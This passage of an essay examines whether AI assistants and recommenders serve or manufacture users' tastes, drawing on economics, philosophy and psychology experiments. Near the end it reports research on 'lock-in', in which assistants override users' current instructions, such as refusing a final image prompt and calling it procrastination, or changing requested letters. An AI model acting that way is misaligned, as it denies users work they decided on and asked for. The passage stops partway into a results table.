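In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked the belief that a rich country should keep producing more because its people still want more. He thought that wants could justify production only if they arose independently of it. He gave the example of a man whom demons visit every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. We would have good reason to help him find these goods. But if he had bred the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons than with more goods.

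Galbraith argued that in a rich society, wants increasingly depend on the process that satisfies them, which he called the dependence effect. This happens passively when people want what their neighbours buy, and actively when producers advertise. He objected to the circularity of justifying production by the wants it creates. He did not object to strange or frivolous wants as such, and accepted that a society could have an excellent case for satisfying them. He compared economists who ignore the circularity to a humanitarian who keeps collecting money for hospital beds and does not notice that the town doctor is running people over to fill them.

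The worked example about Ines has the same structure. If we treat the score as a rough measure of how much she gets from a book, a year of slightly stranger novels raised the score of her best option from 2.0 (Book A) to 2.4 (Book B), and the company can call that a success. Galbraith would reply that the assistant created the want that Book B satisfies. Moving from Book A to Book B is a loss of 1.1 by her January weights, which gave Book B only 0.9, but a gain of 0.4 by her December weights. We can't use her satisfaction in December to decide which set of weights is the right one.

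Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, raises a similar worry about AI systems, which may become very good at satisfying wants that they help to "induce, intensify, or narrow". Including "intensify" and "narrow" is useful because an assistant that offers Ines only detective stories may strengthen and narrow a want she already has without creating a new one.

Galbraith also claimed that a want cannot be very urgent if advertising can create it, because nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he needs food. This is less convincing, since people sometimes need to be told about things that matter a great deal to them, such as a treatment for an illness they thought was untreatable.

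### Hayek's reply

In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1961) accepted Galbraith's premise but denied that anything followed from it. He pointed out that our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools deliberately give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to help. If wants had no value when other people produced them in us, literature would be worthless, and so would nearly all of civilisation.

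This seems to refute the claim that created wants are unimportant, but it counts less against the weaker claim that satisfying a created want is poor evidence of benefit. A teacher who gets a pupil to love Trollope can say what is good about Trollope, and we can consider whether she is right. If she could point only to the pupil's enjoyment, her case would be no stronger than that of a teacher who had trained him to love railway timetables.

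Hayek also argued that no producer can decide what consumers will want. Galbraith wrote that wants are the "fruits of" production, or that production "creates" them, and Hayek thought these phrases implied, without quite stating, that producers determine what people want. Each producer tries to influence consumers, but so do all its competitors, and their uncoordinated efforts are only one part of the environment in which people acquire their tastes. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could decide what consumers would want. Even if each consumer faced pressure from only one producer, he expected the example of other people to offset any harm fairly soon.

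An assistant that shapes one person at a time weakens both of these protections. Rival publishers can still try to interest Ines in their books, but if she finds books mainly through the assistant, she will hear about theirs only when the assistant mentions them. Her colleagues' example may not help much either. Two neighbours who saw the same advert in the 1950s could discuss it, but Ines's colleagues each get their own recommendations, so they have no particular reason to notice that hers have drifted. If they use the same company's assistant, their example may even pass on the assistant's influence.

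On the other hand, Ines still has friends, a library and many opinions that she did not get from software. The experiments described earlier found effects on people's choices, often modest or short-lived, and nothing close to control over what they want. So the condition under which Hayek would have agreed with Galbraith does not hold. Galbraith's argument still has some force, since it would be odd if it applied only once a producer had complete control. Ines's satisfaction seems to become weaker evidence that she benefits as the assistant's share of the influences on her grows. Hayek's reply therefore applies to an assistant like hers only to the extent that other influences still reach her.

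### Three views of advertising

The disagreement between Galbraith and Hayek is partly about what advertising does to people. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) sorts a century of research into three views of why consumers respond to it.

On the persuasive view, which dominated the first half of the twentieth century, advertising changes people's tastes. It makes them loyal to a brand for no good reason, which lets the seller charge more. On the informative view, which became influential in the 1960s through economists of the Chicago School, people know too little about which products exist and what they cost, and they learn more from advertising. This makes it easier to switch between sellers, so prices tend to fall. On the complementary view, people have fixed preferences, and they value the advertising itself alongside the product. Someone who cares about social prestige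 may get more of it from a watch that everyone has seen advertised, even if the adverts contained no information.

These views can disagree about whether a purchase made someone better off. Suppose Ines would have paid at most £8 for two extra novels before an advertising campaign, and would pay up to £12 after it. The novels cost £10 together, so she buys them.

| View | What the campaign did | How to value the novels | Result for Ines |
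|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | Changed her taste | By what they were worth to her before (£8) | Loss of £2 |
| Informative | Told her what the novels were like | By what they are worth now that she knows (£12) | Gain of £2, if what it told her was true |
| Complementary | Added something she already valued | By what they are worth with the advertising included (£12) | Gain of £2 |

The first row uses a method that the economist Dorothea Braithwaite proposed in 1928. She treated a person's demand before the advertising as the expression of their true preferences, and judged the advertising by those preferences. If the price stays the same, any extra purchases count as a loss, because anyone who truly wanted the goods at that price would already have bought them. Bagwell explains that consumers can gain on this measure only if the advertising also lowers the price, and even then they may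 not.

Only the persuasive view can distinguish serving a taste from manufacturing one. On the other two views, Ines's taste stays the same throughout, so nobody has manufactured a new one. But the persuasive view needs a true taste to compare the new one with. Braithwaite used the taste that existed before the campaign. If Hayek is right, that taste also came from other people, and probably from earlier campaigns, so it is not obvious why it, rather than the new one, should count as the true taste.

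A critic of advertising does not always have to settle whether a taste is a person's own. Economists have built models in which firms advertise too much even when judged by the tastes people have after the advertising, because what is profitable for one firm may be wasteful for everybody together. This is an objection to the amount of advertising, and it leaves open whether the resulting tastes are people's own.

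Bagwell concludes from the empirical work that no single view is right in all settings, and this is plausible for an assistant too. The assistant informs Ines when it tells her about a book she had never heard of, but the persuasive view seems to fit better when it spends a year moving her towards open endings, unless all tastes are fixed.

### The view that tastes never change

Stigler and Becker (1977) took the title of *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* from the Latin saying that there is no disputing about tastes. They proposed that we don't argue about tastes for the same reason that we don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which are there, will still be there next year, and are the same for everyone. They attributed apparent changes in taste to changes in prices, incomes, knowledge or skill.

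Stigler and Becker's main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they tend to like it, and he treated this as a change in their tastes. Stigler and Becker suggested instead that people have a constant taste for music appreciation, which they produce for themselves out of time and skill. Listening builds up the skill, which they called consumption capital. An experienced listener therefore gets more appreciation out of each hour than a beginner does, and so produces more of it.

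Their account of heroin describes the opposite effect. The user wants euphoria, but each dose reduces the user's capacity to produce it later, so the user needs more and more heroin to get the same euphoria. The person's underlying taste does not change in either case.

We can describe Ines's year in the same way. Suppose that her weight on novelty stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 2, and that what she gets out of a book's novelty is the novelty multiplied by her skill at reading strange novels:

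score = (2 × resolution) + (0.5 × skill × novelty)

If her skill is 1 in January, Book B scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. If a year of practice raises her skill to 4, it scores 0.4 + 2 = 2.4. These are the same scores as before. The two descriptions predict the same choices in every case, so we couldn't tell which is right from any record of what she accepts. But we would judge the assistant very differently depending on whether it changed what she wants or gave her a year of practice that improved her reading.

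Stigler and Becker treated advertising similarly, and named Galbraith as their opponent. People buy goods to get something further, such as prestige or a calm evening, and advertising changes how much of it they believe a product will give them. Suppose Ines thinks a £12 novel will give her three calm evenings, at £4 each. If an advert convinces her that it will give her four, the price of an evening falls to £3, and she may well buy more such evenings. Stigler and Becker say this works whether she believes the advert "correctly or incorrectly".

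Their theory therefore doesn't distinguish serving a taste from manufacturing one, but it still distinguishes true claims from false ones. It also distinguishes experiences that increase a person's capacity for later enjoyment from those that reduce it. Practice at reading strange novels increases what Ines can enjoy later. Novels with tidy endings might work more like heroin in their model, if each one left her slightly less able to enjoy anything else. They called this kind of effect "harmful" only in a technical sense, and did not think that consuming such goods was necessarily unwise. In their model, stopping someone from using heroin would make that person worse off if they had accurately foreseen the consequences.

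Stigler and Becker admitted that the claim that tastes are fixed could not be proved directly. They recommended treating tastes as stable because this makes economists look for explanations instead of giving up. That is a sensible policy for research, but a poor reason to tell Ines that nobody can have changed her taste. Dietrich and List reject a similar attempt to explain all changes of preference as changes of information. It is also too easy to redescribe a changed taste as a constant one. Someone could say that a man who joined a cult always had the same taste for belonging and has simply become more skilled at producing it, but that would not explain what had happened to him.

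### Wanting to want it

If tastes do change, Ines's new taste needs a test other than whether it came from outside. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* proposed looking at what people want to want. He imagined an addict who craves a drug but also wants to stop taking it, and who wants the desire to stop to be the one he acts on. When he acts on the craving instead, Frankfurt thinks the addict can truthfully say that a force other than his own made him take the drug, even though the craving is in one sense obviously his.

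On one view, a desire is a person's own if they endorse it, meaning that they have a second-order preference to have that desire. This gives a plausible result when Ines asks an AI assistant to help her enjoy more demanding books. By December she likes them and is glad that she does, so the taste seems to be hers, although the assistant did much to develop it. If she can't stop reading an endless serial that she wishes she could put down, the view plausibly implies that her desire to keep reading isn't her own.

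People have no second-order preference about many of their tastes, though. Most people who like cinnamon have never considered whether they want to like it. Frankfurt later put more weight on being satisfied with a desire, in the sense of having no interest in changing it. This criterion fits a liking for cinnamon better, but it makes the test very easy to pass, since a well-designed assistant would leave nearly everyone satisfied with whatever it had taught them to like.

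The philosopher Gary Watson raised a more general problem in 1975. A second-order desire is just another desire. If Ines's liking for strange novels needs an endorsement before it counts as hers, the endorsement seems to need one too, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that people can commit themselves decisively to a desire, after which further questions about higher orders have no point. This stops the regress, but it doesn't explain where the commitment gets its authority.

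The regress might matter outside philosophy because endorsements may not be hard to produce. Suppose the publisher's campaign includes regular remarks about how perceptive readers of experimental fiction are. Over the year, Ines comes to like strange novels and to be proud of liking them. She now endorses the taste because of the same campaign that gave it to her. Ashton and Franklin saw the same gap in their own proposal about meta-preferences.

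Frankfurt accepted that if people identify with what moves them, it does not matter how they came to do so. This view has some merit, since everyone's higher-order attitudes came from somewhere, usually from parents and schools. But it has a strange implication. If a campaign changed only what Ines reads, her new taste might not be her own, but it would count as hers if the campaign also made her approve of what she reads.

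### Learning where a taste came from

John Christman thinks history does matter. In his 1991 paper *Autonomy and Personal History*, he proposed that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended. Their reflection must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and not itself the result of something that prevents them from reflecting properly. This last condition covers the remarks about perceptive readers, provided we can decide that flattery prevents proper reflection.

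To apply the test to Ines, we would tell her everything about the year, including that the publisher paid for it, that the assistant chose each book to be slightly stranger than the last, and that she had not asked for this. She might well say that she would have resisted if she had known, in which case her new taste fails the test.

But Ines might also say that she is furious with the company and still loves the books. This reaction is common. A man may be embarrassed to discover that he took up opera only to impress a snobbish uncle, yet like opera as much as before. In later work, Christman asked instead whether people would feel alienated from a desire after reflecting on how they acquired it. Ines doesn't feel alienated from her taste, so it counts as her own on the later version. The two versions therefore disagree about the case that worries us, in which a person objects to how someone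 changed her but is happy with the change.

The test seems to conflate whether the company wronged Ines with whether the taste is hers. She can consistently say yes to both, so showing that a taste now belongs to someone does not seem to excuse whoever produced it.

Another problem is that the plan may have changed the person who judges it. If we had described it to Ines in January, she might have refused. By the time she hears the story in December, she has spent a year with these books and may not mind. Christman's condition about reflection helps when something has damaged a person's ability to reflect, but it doesn't help here, because Ines can still reflect well and only her tastes are different.

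Software makes the historical test easier to use in one respect. Few people could reconstruct how they came to like crime fiction, but an assistant could keep a complete log of what it offered Ines, when, and for what purpose, and show it to her. She could learn much more from the log about the origins of her tastes than most people know about theirs, but not what she would have liked otherwise, because that depends on the baseline.

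### Tastes that fit what is on offer

People's preferences can change without anyone trying to influence them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person comes to want something less because they cannot have it, through a process they neither choose nor notice. The fox in the fable, for example, can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used this idea against utilitarians, who judge a state of affairs by how far it satisfies people's wants. If people stop wanting whatever is out of reach, a society could score well by that standard while offering them very little.

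Elster distinguished this from character planning, in which someone deliberately tries to want what is possible. A runner who accepts that an injury has ended her racing, and works at enjoying long walks, has not fooled herself. He also distinguished it from learning. Someone who has tried both the city and the country and prefers the country is judging from experience that the fox lacks.

An assistant that offers Ines only tidy detective stories could produce an adaptive preference. She might stop wanting other books because she never sees any, and then report that she is perfectly happy. Her taste would pass Frankfurt's test, since she is satisfied with it. It would probably pass Christman's too, because she would find little to resist in how it developed. Elster explains why we might still doubt that the taste is her own, even if no one intended to narrow it.

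It is less clear whether the example fits Ines, because the fox couldn't reach the grapes, whereas she can walk into a library. But people adapt to the options they think they have, and someone who has used one assistant for years may know little about what else there is. One way to check is to put some more unusual novels back on her list and see whether she wants them. If she does, her earlier indifference looks like the fox's. If she tries several and goes back to detective stories, she prefers them from experience, and it would be condescending to insist that her taste is not her own.

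### When the earlier self cannot judge

The publisher's year looked bad partly because Ines would have refused it in January. But people sometimes become very glad of changes they could not have judged beforehand. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul asks how someone could rationally decide to become a vampire. In her thought experiment, people who have become vampires say it is wonderful, but nobody can know what it is like before trying it, and becoming one would also change what a person cares about. Paul thinks some real decisions, such as having a first child, have the same structure.

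Learning to enjoy experimental novels is a much milder experience, but it raises a similar difficulty. In January, Ines does not know what it is like to enjoy them. If she refuses because they irritate her, she is judging by a reaction that the change would remove. If she relies on her delight in December, she is using the new taste to justify itself. Paul suggests that people in this position can decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like, instead of trying to predict whether they will enjoy it. The assistant could offer Ines that choice in January. On this view, the publisher's version of the year goes wrong because nobody asked her, even though neither she nor the publisher could have predicted whether she would like the result.

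Paul's account fits a single decision best. Agnes Callard's 2018 book *Aspiration* describes people who gradually acquire a value through their own efforts. Someone who signs up for a music appreciation class doesn't yet love the music, but senses that it has something to appreciate and wants to get better at appreciating it. Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic because they anticipate a better understanding than the student has now. An ambitious person, by contrast, already knows what they value and is trying to get more of it.

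This describes Ines's request for help better than the idea of a second-order preference does. She suspects that demanding books have something to offer, but she has no clear picture of a taste for the assistant to install. She would probably want it to tell her when she has missed the point of a book. For Callard, the final taste is hers largely because of the work she puts in. If so, an assistant that arranged the books so skilfully that she acquired the taste without effort would not make it her own achievement.

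Callard's account also assumes that there is something to appreciate, so that an aspirant can succeed or fail at seeing it. This is plausible for music and serious novels. It is compatible with the idea that no option is simply correct in matters of taste, despite some tension between the two, because a person can learn to hear how a fugue works and still prefer pop songs.

Effort can't be necessary for owning a taste, in any case, because we acquire many of our favourite things with no effort at all.

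### Tastes learnt from a partner

In *Why We Like Things*, Nguyen describes tastes she picked up from her girlfriend. She never ordered cardamom pastries until she lived with her girlfriend, who had grown up speaking Swedish at home and baked cardamom buns on Saturday mornings. Now she always orders them. She also learnt about much of her favourite music from her girlfriend, and still plays one of the albums for friends as if she had found it herself. In the months after they broke up, she mostly listened to music that the two of them had listened and danced to together.

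Few people would say the girlfriend manufactured these tastes, even though Nguyen did not ask for them, did not work for them, and had no earlier wish to like cardamom. She admired her girlfriend and wanted to be like her, which is not the detached state of mind a philosopher might recommend for reflection. She writes that "we are not self-made in our tastes" and does not seem to mind.

She considers two theorists who would be more suspicious. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that tastes follow social class and that people cultivate them to gain standing. The critic René Girard argued that we desire things because other people desire them. Nguyen finds both too cynical, and quotes a reply to Girard by the literary scholar Joshua Landy. Landy argues that other people can't choose for us "precisely because there are too many other people, with too many different opinions". This is very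 close to Hayek's point about competing producers and has the same weakness, since it holds only as long as people hear from many others and not mainly from one.

Suppose Ines picks up a taste for cardamom from an AI assistant that suggests recipes, rather than from a human teacher. Her case differs from Nguyen's in several ways, and we can test whether each one matters by changing it alone.

The girlfriend liked the buns herself, so Nguyen could learn something about them from her enjoyment, whereas the assistant has never eaten one. But a librarian may introduce people to science fiction that he can't stand, and nobody accuses him of manufacturing their taste for it. The assistant's suggestions also draw indirectly on human experience. Nguyen cites another literary scholar, Leif Weatherby, who observes that language models already incorporate human judgements of taste, from literary criticism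 to ratings of their answers. So the assistant's lack of first-hand experience does not seem important by itself.

The girlfriend was making breakfast, and as far as we know she had no stake in how much cardamom people ate. If she had secretly had an arrangement with a Swedish bakery, most people would feel quite differently about those Saturday mornings, even though the buns were the same and Nguyen liked them just as much. Conversely, if the assistant suggested cardamom only because the recipe suited what was in the cupboard, the worry would mostly disappear. The teacher's aim therefore seems to matter more than whether the teacher is a person.

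Partners also influence each other. Nguyen draws on Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant, in which someone who makes a judgement of taste tries to "woo the consent" of others and imagines how they would respond. Everyone in the conversation then has a chance to persuade the others. If Ines tells her assistant that cardamom tastes of soap, it will update its model of her and stop suggesting cardamom, but she hasn't persuaded it of anything. This may make an assistant a duller teacher than a girlfriend, but it doesn't mean the assistant manufactures her tastes. The lack of mutual influence matters more if the assistant replaces the people Ines would otherwise have argued with.

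Finally, a single assistant may teach millions of people, whereas a girlfriend teaches one person and other people's partners teach them other things. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that by allocating people's attention, recommendation algorithms can influence who they are as well as what they do. If every user drifts towards whatever is easiest to sell, each person's taste may pass the tests above, but the variety that Landy and Hayek relied on will still have shrunk. The philosophers' tests would not detect this, because they all apply to one person at a time.

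### Which preferences count towards welfare

Engineers who build recommender systems have mostly avoided these questions by assuming an answer. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, describe the usual story in the research literature, in which a system estimates people's preferences and uses them to recommend good items. They point out that this story is a moral justification as well as a technical description, because it assumes that an outcome is better for people when it satisfies more of their preferences. They argue that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on old economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted.

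At seven in the morning, Ines accepted a book that the assistant recommended. Concluding that this was good for her requires three assumptions. The first is that her choice expressed a preference, although she may have been too tired to keep scrolling. The second is that satisfying the preference makes her life better, although she may wish she did not have it, or may have formed it because she never saw anything else. The third is that the preference existed independently of the assistant. If the assistant's earlier recommendations helped to create it, an accurate prediction partly reflects the assistant's influence on her.

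Khosrowi and Beck's criticism has more force when someone uses a recommender for a year than for a single evening, because over a year the same system both measures what people like and affects it. For one evening, engineers don't need a theory of welfare to recommend a detective story, any more than a bookseller does. Khosrowi and Beck sketch an interdisciplinary research programme to work out which preferences a recommender ought to estimate.

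The tests in this section suggest some candidates, such as preferences that people endorse, would keep after learning how they formed, or developed with a reasonable range of options in view. To use any of these, a company would have to collect information other than people's choices. Ines's record of accepted books doesn't include this information. If a company judges the assistant in December by whether she accepts tonight's book, it is already using her December weights.

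## How being told why you like something can change you

The easiest way to collect that information is to ask. The assistant could show Ines its note about solved endings and night shifts, and ask whether she agrees. She could then correct its mistakes. But if she has never thought about why she reads crime novels, she may accept the explanation because it sounds right, and then start choosing books that fit it.

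### How a description can make itself true

The process would go like this:

1. The assistant infers from Ines's reading that she likes solved endings because they calm her.
2. It tells her so, or acts on the inference in a way she notices, such as by labelling a list "Calm endings for after your shift".
3. Ines takes this as information about herself. She had never put it that way, but it seems to fit.
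4. She begins to pick books for their endings, and tells a colleague that she can't stand a loose end.
5. The assistant records her new choices, which agree with the note, and becomes more confident in it.

Ines could break the loop by dismissing the label. If she never notices it, a simpler loop can still run. The assistant offers mostly tidy novels, she accepts them, and they fill her record. The evidence for the note then grows even though Ines hasn't changed.

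The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, a false rumour that a bank is about to fail leads its customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. The note on Ines could likewise start out false in January and become true by December.

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effects" for a related process, in which people can learn how experts have classified them and change in response. One of his main examples was multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in the 1970s and 1980s, patients' behaviour changed, and clinicians revised their account of the condition. People may also resist a label or outgrow it. Hacking was writing about categories that whole professions use, so applying his idea to one reader's profile stretches it a little. But the loop could run faster with an assistant, because it can revise its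 description of Ines every night, while psychiatrists take years to revise a diagnostic manual.

A small model shows why a note's accuracy can't tell us which way the influence ran. Suppose Ines's weight on solved endings is really 1, instead of the 2 in the earlier example, but the note implies that it is 2. Each month she moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the note, and the assistant moves the note a fraction *b* of the way towards her:

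new weight = weight + a × (note − weight)

new note = note + b × (weight − note)

Each month, the gap between them shrinks to (1 − a − b) times its size, and they converge on (b × starting weight + a × starting note) / (a + b).

| a (Ines adapts) | b (the assistant adapts) | Final weight and note | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.00 | The assistant corrected its mistake |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.25 | Mostly the assistant adapted |
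| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.75 | Mostly Ines adapted |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2.00 | Ines came to fit the note |

In all four rows the gap falls from 1 to 0.6 after a month and is below 0.01 after ten, so a company that tracked only the size of its errors would see the same improvement in each. It could learn more by checking how far the note had moved, although Ines's taste might also have drifted for other reasons. Nobody seems to have measured *a* for an AI assistant, but several older experiments suggest it could be above zero.

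### How well people know their own reasons

An outside account of why people like something can affect them more if they don't already know the reason, and *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that they often don't. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The researchers found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

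Another of their experiments is closer to Ines's situation. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both. The cuts did not detectably change how moving the students found the extract. But 86% of those who had read about the crib said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read about it predicted that it would. The readers seem to have relied on a plausible theory of what makes fiction moving. An assistant could offer Ines an equally plausible theory about detective stories, and she might have no better way to check it than the students had.

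Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to tell us about. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* notes that different parts of psychology disagree widely about how well people can introspect on their choices. Someone could fail to notice that position affected her choice and still know that she wanted stockings that would last. Similarly, Ines may be a good judge of whether endings calm her, even if she doesn't realise that she tends to take the last book on the list.

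### Putting a taste into words

Trying to say why you like something can change your preference for it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, asked 43 women at the University of Virginia to rate five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, including captioned photographs of cats. About half of the women first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter threw the written reasons away and later told the women they could take a poster home, which they chose in private.

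In the control group, 20 of 21 women (95%) took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 (64%) who had given reasons. About 25 days later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they meant to keep it, how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it. On a standardised scale combining the answers, the women who had given reasons averaged −0.26, against 0.26 for the control group.

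Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the women giving more weight, when they wrote down reasons, to features that were easy to describe. It was easier to say something nice about a cat with a caption than to say what was good about a Monet. On this account, the women returned to their usual weights once they stopped analysing, but those who had chosen the cat poster still had it. The attitudes implied by their written reasons closely matched their ratings, with an average correlation of 0.93. The change in ratings appeared mainly among women who had taken few art courses, although the evidence for this difference was weak.

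One result fits the explanation less well. Women who gave reasons but still took an art poster were also less satisfied than controls who took one (−0.10 against 0.23), and they can't have been regretting a switch to a humorous poster. The groups were too small for this to be strong evidence. Only six women who gave reasons and took a humorous poster answered the follow-up questions.

Two of the same researchers, Wilson and Schooler (1991), had earlier reported in *Thinking too much* that students who analysed why they liked different strawberry jams agreed less with expert ratings than students who did not. But Wilson and colleagues recognised that disagreeing with experts about jam is not necessarily a mistake, so the later study's measure of satisfaction is more useful for matters of taste.

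The women in the poster experiment came up with their own reasons, whereas Ines's assistant would supply one and store it. The experimenter threw the women's reasons away, and they could then go back to judging posters as they usually did. A stored reason can go on affecting which books Ines sees, and she may read it again every time the assistant recommends a book. But Wilson and colleagues thought that people are less easily misled when they know a subject well, or when the plausible reasons are few and mostly correct, as they are for liking a can opener. Someone who has read detective stories for years may not be easy to mislead about them.

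### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. They proposed to do so with a method called choice blindness.

In an experiment published in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by citing features that only the face they had rejected had, such as earrings.

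People may also come to prefer what they wrongly think they chose, which matters more for Ines. In a 2014 study by the same group, people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues applied the method to political opinions, secretly altering some of people's survey answers. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. Their attitudes moved towards the altered answers, and the change was still detectable a week later. The change was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for the opinions they supposedly held. These results suggest that explaining a preference helps to establish it, even when somebody else invented it.

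An AI assistant can accidentally do something similar to swapping the photographs when it records a preference the user never expressed. ChatGPT recorded that one user liked Nirvana after the user asked for similar bands. If an assistant tells Ines that she loved a novel she merely finished, and then asks what she loved about it, it is unintentionally running a version of the experiment. However, choice blindness experiments give people false information about *what* they chose, so we can learn less from them about what happens when people get a possibly true account of *why*.

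### Adverts that describe the people who see them

An advert can suggest what somebody is like without saying so. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, found that people sometimes adjust their view of themselves to match. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of the paper's four studies. In it, 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then all saw the same advert, for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advert was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on characteristics such as age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation.

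Students who thought the advert reflected their browsing were more likely than the others to say it implied they had sophisticated tastes in food, and to say they would buy a discount voucher. Students who thought it reflected their age and gender were no more likely to buy than those who got no explanation. In another experiment, people who believed an advert for an environmentally friendly product was based on their behaviour saw themselves as greener. They also became more interested in giving to an environmental charity, so the effect extended beyond the product being advertised.

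Nobody had really analysed the students' browsing to choose the restaurant advert, so believing that someone had was enough to affect them. But the implied description had to be plausible, since adverts for outdoor products did not affect how people with no interest in the outdoors saw themselves. People are therefore somewhat protected against absurd profiles, but a system that infers their interests more accurately may have more influence on how they see themselves.

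If Kaptein and Eckles are right, disclosure tends to weaken persuasion profiles, but in this study it produced the effect. In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are, but can they change you too?*, the researchers point out that the advertising industry's AdChoices icon, meant partly to reassure people about targeting, may be what allows targeted adverts to change how people see themselves. The two findings are compatible because telling people that an advert is personalised can make them suspicious of the seller, but it also tells them that someone has drawn a conclusion about them from their behaviour.

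An assistant that recommends a book "because solved endings calm you" describes Ines much more directly than a restaurant slogan would, but it may flatter her less. People presumably enjoy thinking of themselves as sophisticated or green, and they may not adopt a neutral description as readily.

### Ratings that pull other ratings

A system can influence people's reports of what they like without giving any reason. In 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues published three laboratory experiments in which people saw a rating that had supposedly come from a recommender system, and then rated a television programme or a set of jokes themselves. The researchers had made some of the displayed ratings too high and others too low. People's own ratings moved towards the number they had seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the experiment with jokes, the effect was roughly proportional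 to the distortion. In a 2018 follow-up, displayed ratings also affected how much people were willing to pay for songs.

The ratings may have moved without any change in taste. Most people don't know whether a mildly funny joke deserves three stars or three and a half, so they may use the displayed number as a guide. But the system learns from the ratings either way. Suppose Ines would have given a novel 3 stars on her own, but she sees that the system predicts 4 and gives it 3.4. The system records an error of 0.6 when the real error was 1. It then adjusts her profile less than it should, so its next prediction is also likely to be too high.

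### How firm the evidence is

| Finding | Replication | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| People misjudge what influenced them (Nisbett and Wilson) | Many related results, but psychologists disagree about their meaning | By extension only |
| Giving reasons changes a choice and lowers satisfaction (Wilson and colleagues) | Related results from the same researchers; no well-known independent repeat | By extension only |
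| People defend choices they did not make (Johansson and colleagues, 2005) | Other laboratories have repeated it | By extension only |
| Accepting a false choice changes later preferences (Johansson, Strandberg and colleagues) | Repeated by the same group | By extension only |
| Targeted adverts change how people see themselves (Summers and colleagues) | Four studies in one paper; no well-known independent repeat | Concerns automated targeting, but not assistants |
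| Displayed ratings move people's own ratings (Adomavicius and colleagues) | Several experiments by the same group; anchoring in general replicates well | Concerns recommender systems directly |

The poster experiment needs the most caution. It was small, and a large 2015 test of a related claim did not find the predicted effect. In that test, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues examined whether people make better complex choices after a distraction than after deliberate thought. Wilson and colleagues made a different claim, but both claims depend on deliberation making choices worse.

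None of these experiments showed people an AI system's account of why they liked something and then tracked what they chose. A good test would give some readers an accurate reason, others a plausible false one and the rest none, then let them choose from plainly described books some months later. Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* asserts that people are more likely to keep their views than to question them when a chatbot remembers past conversations. This is plausible, but the article gives no data for it.

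### When the description outlasts the taste

Besides changing to fit the note, Ines might change so that it no longer describes her. Suppose she moves to day work and asks for a novel with an open ending, but the assistant gives her one with a tidy ending because of what it has stored. The old description still influences what she reads, which is often called lock-in.

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) defines lock-in within long conversations as an assistant letting its accumulated understanding of a user override the user's current instruction without the user's authorisation. It is roughly the opposite of sycophancy, in which a model agrees too readily with whatever the user says now. Yang collected 118 public reports of AI systems resisting, redirecting or otherwise mishandling what users wanted, along with some cases that users welcomed. When one person asked for a last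 image prompt, the assistant refused, listing the day's previous "final" attempts and calling the request procrastination. We can't estimate from these reports how common the problem is, because people mostly post about behaviour that surprises or annoys them.

Yang then tested six models. Each talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. In two versions of the conversation, the executive decided the removal was right, then asked for a letter offering Alex the job back. In a third, the executive came to regret the removal, then asked for an announcement that ruled out Alex's return. In a separate test, the models helped a founder work through concerns about taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board.

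| Model | Wrote the letter or announcement about Alex | Changed its content without being asked | Email to the board: as requested / different decision / not written |
|---|---|---|---|
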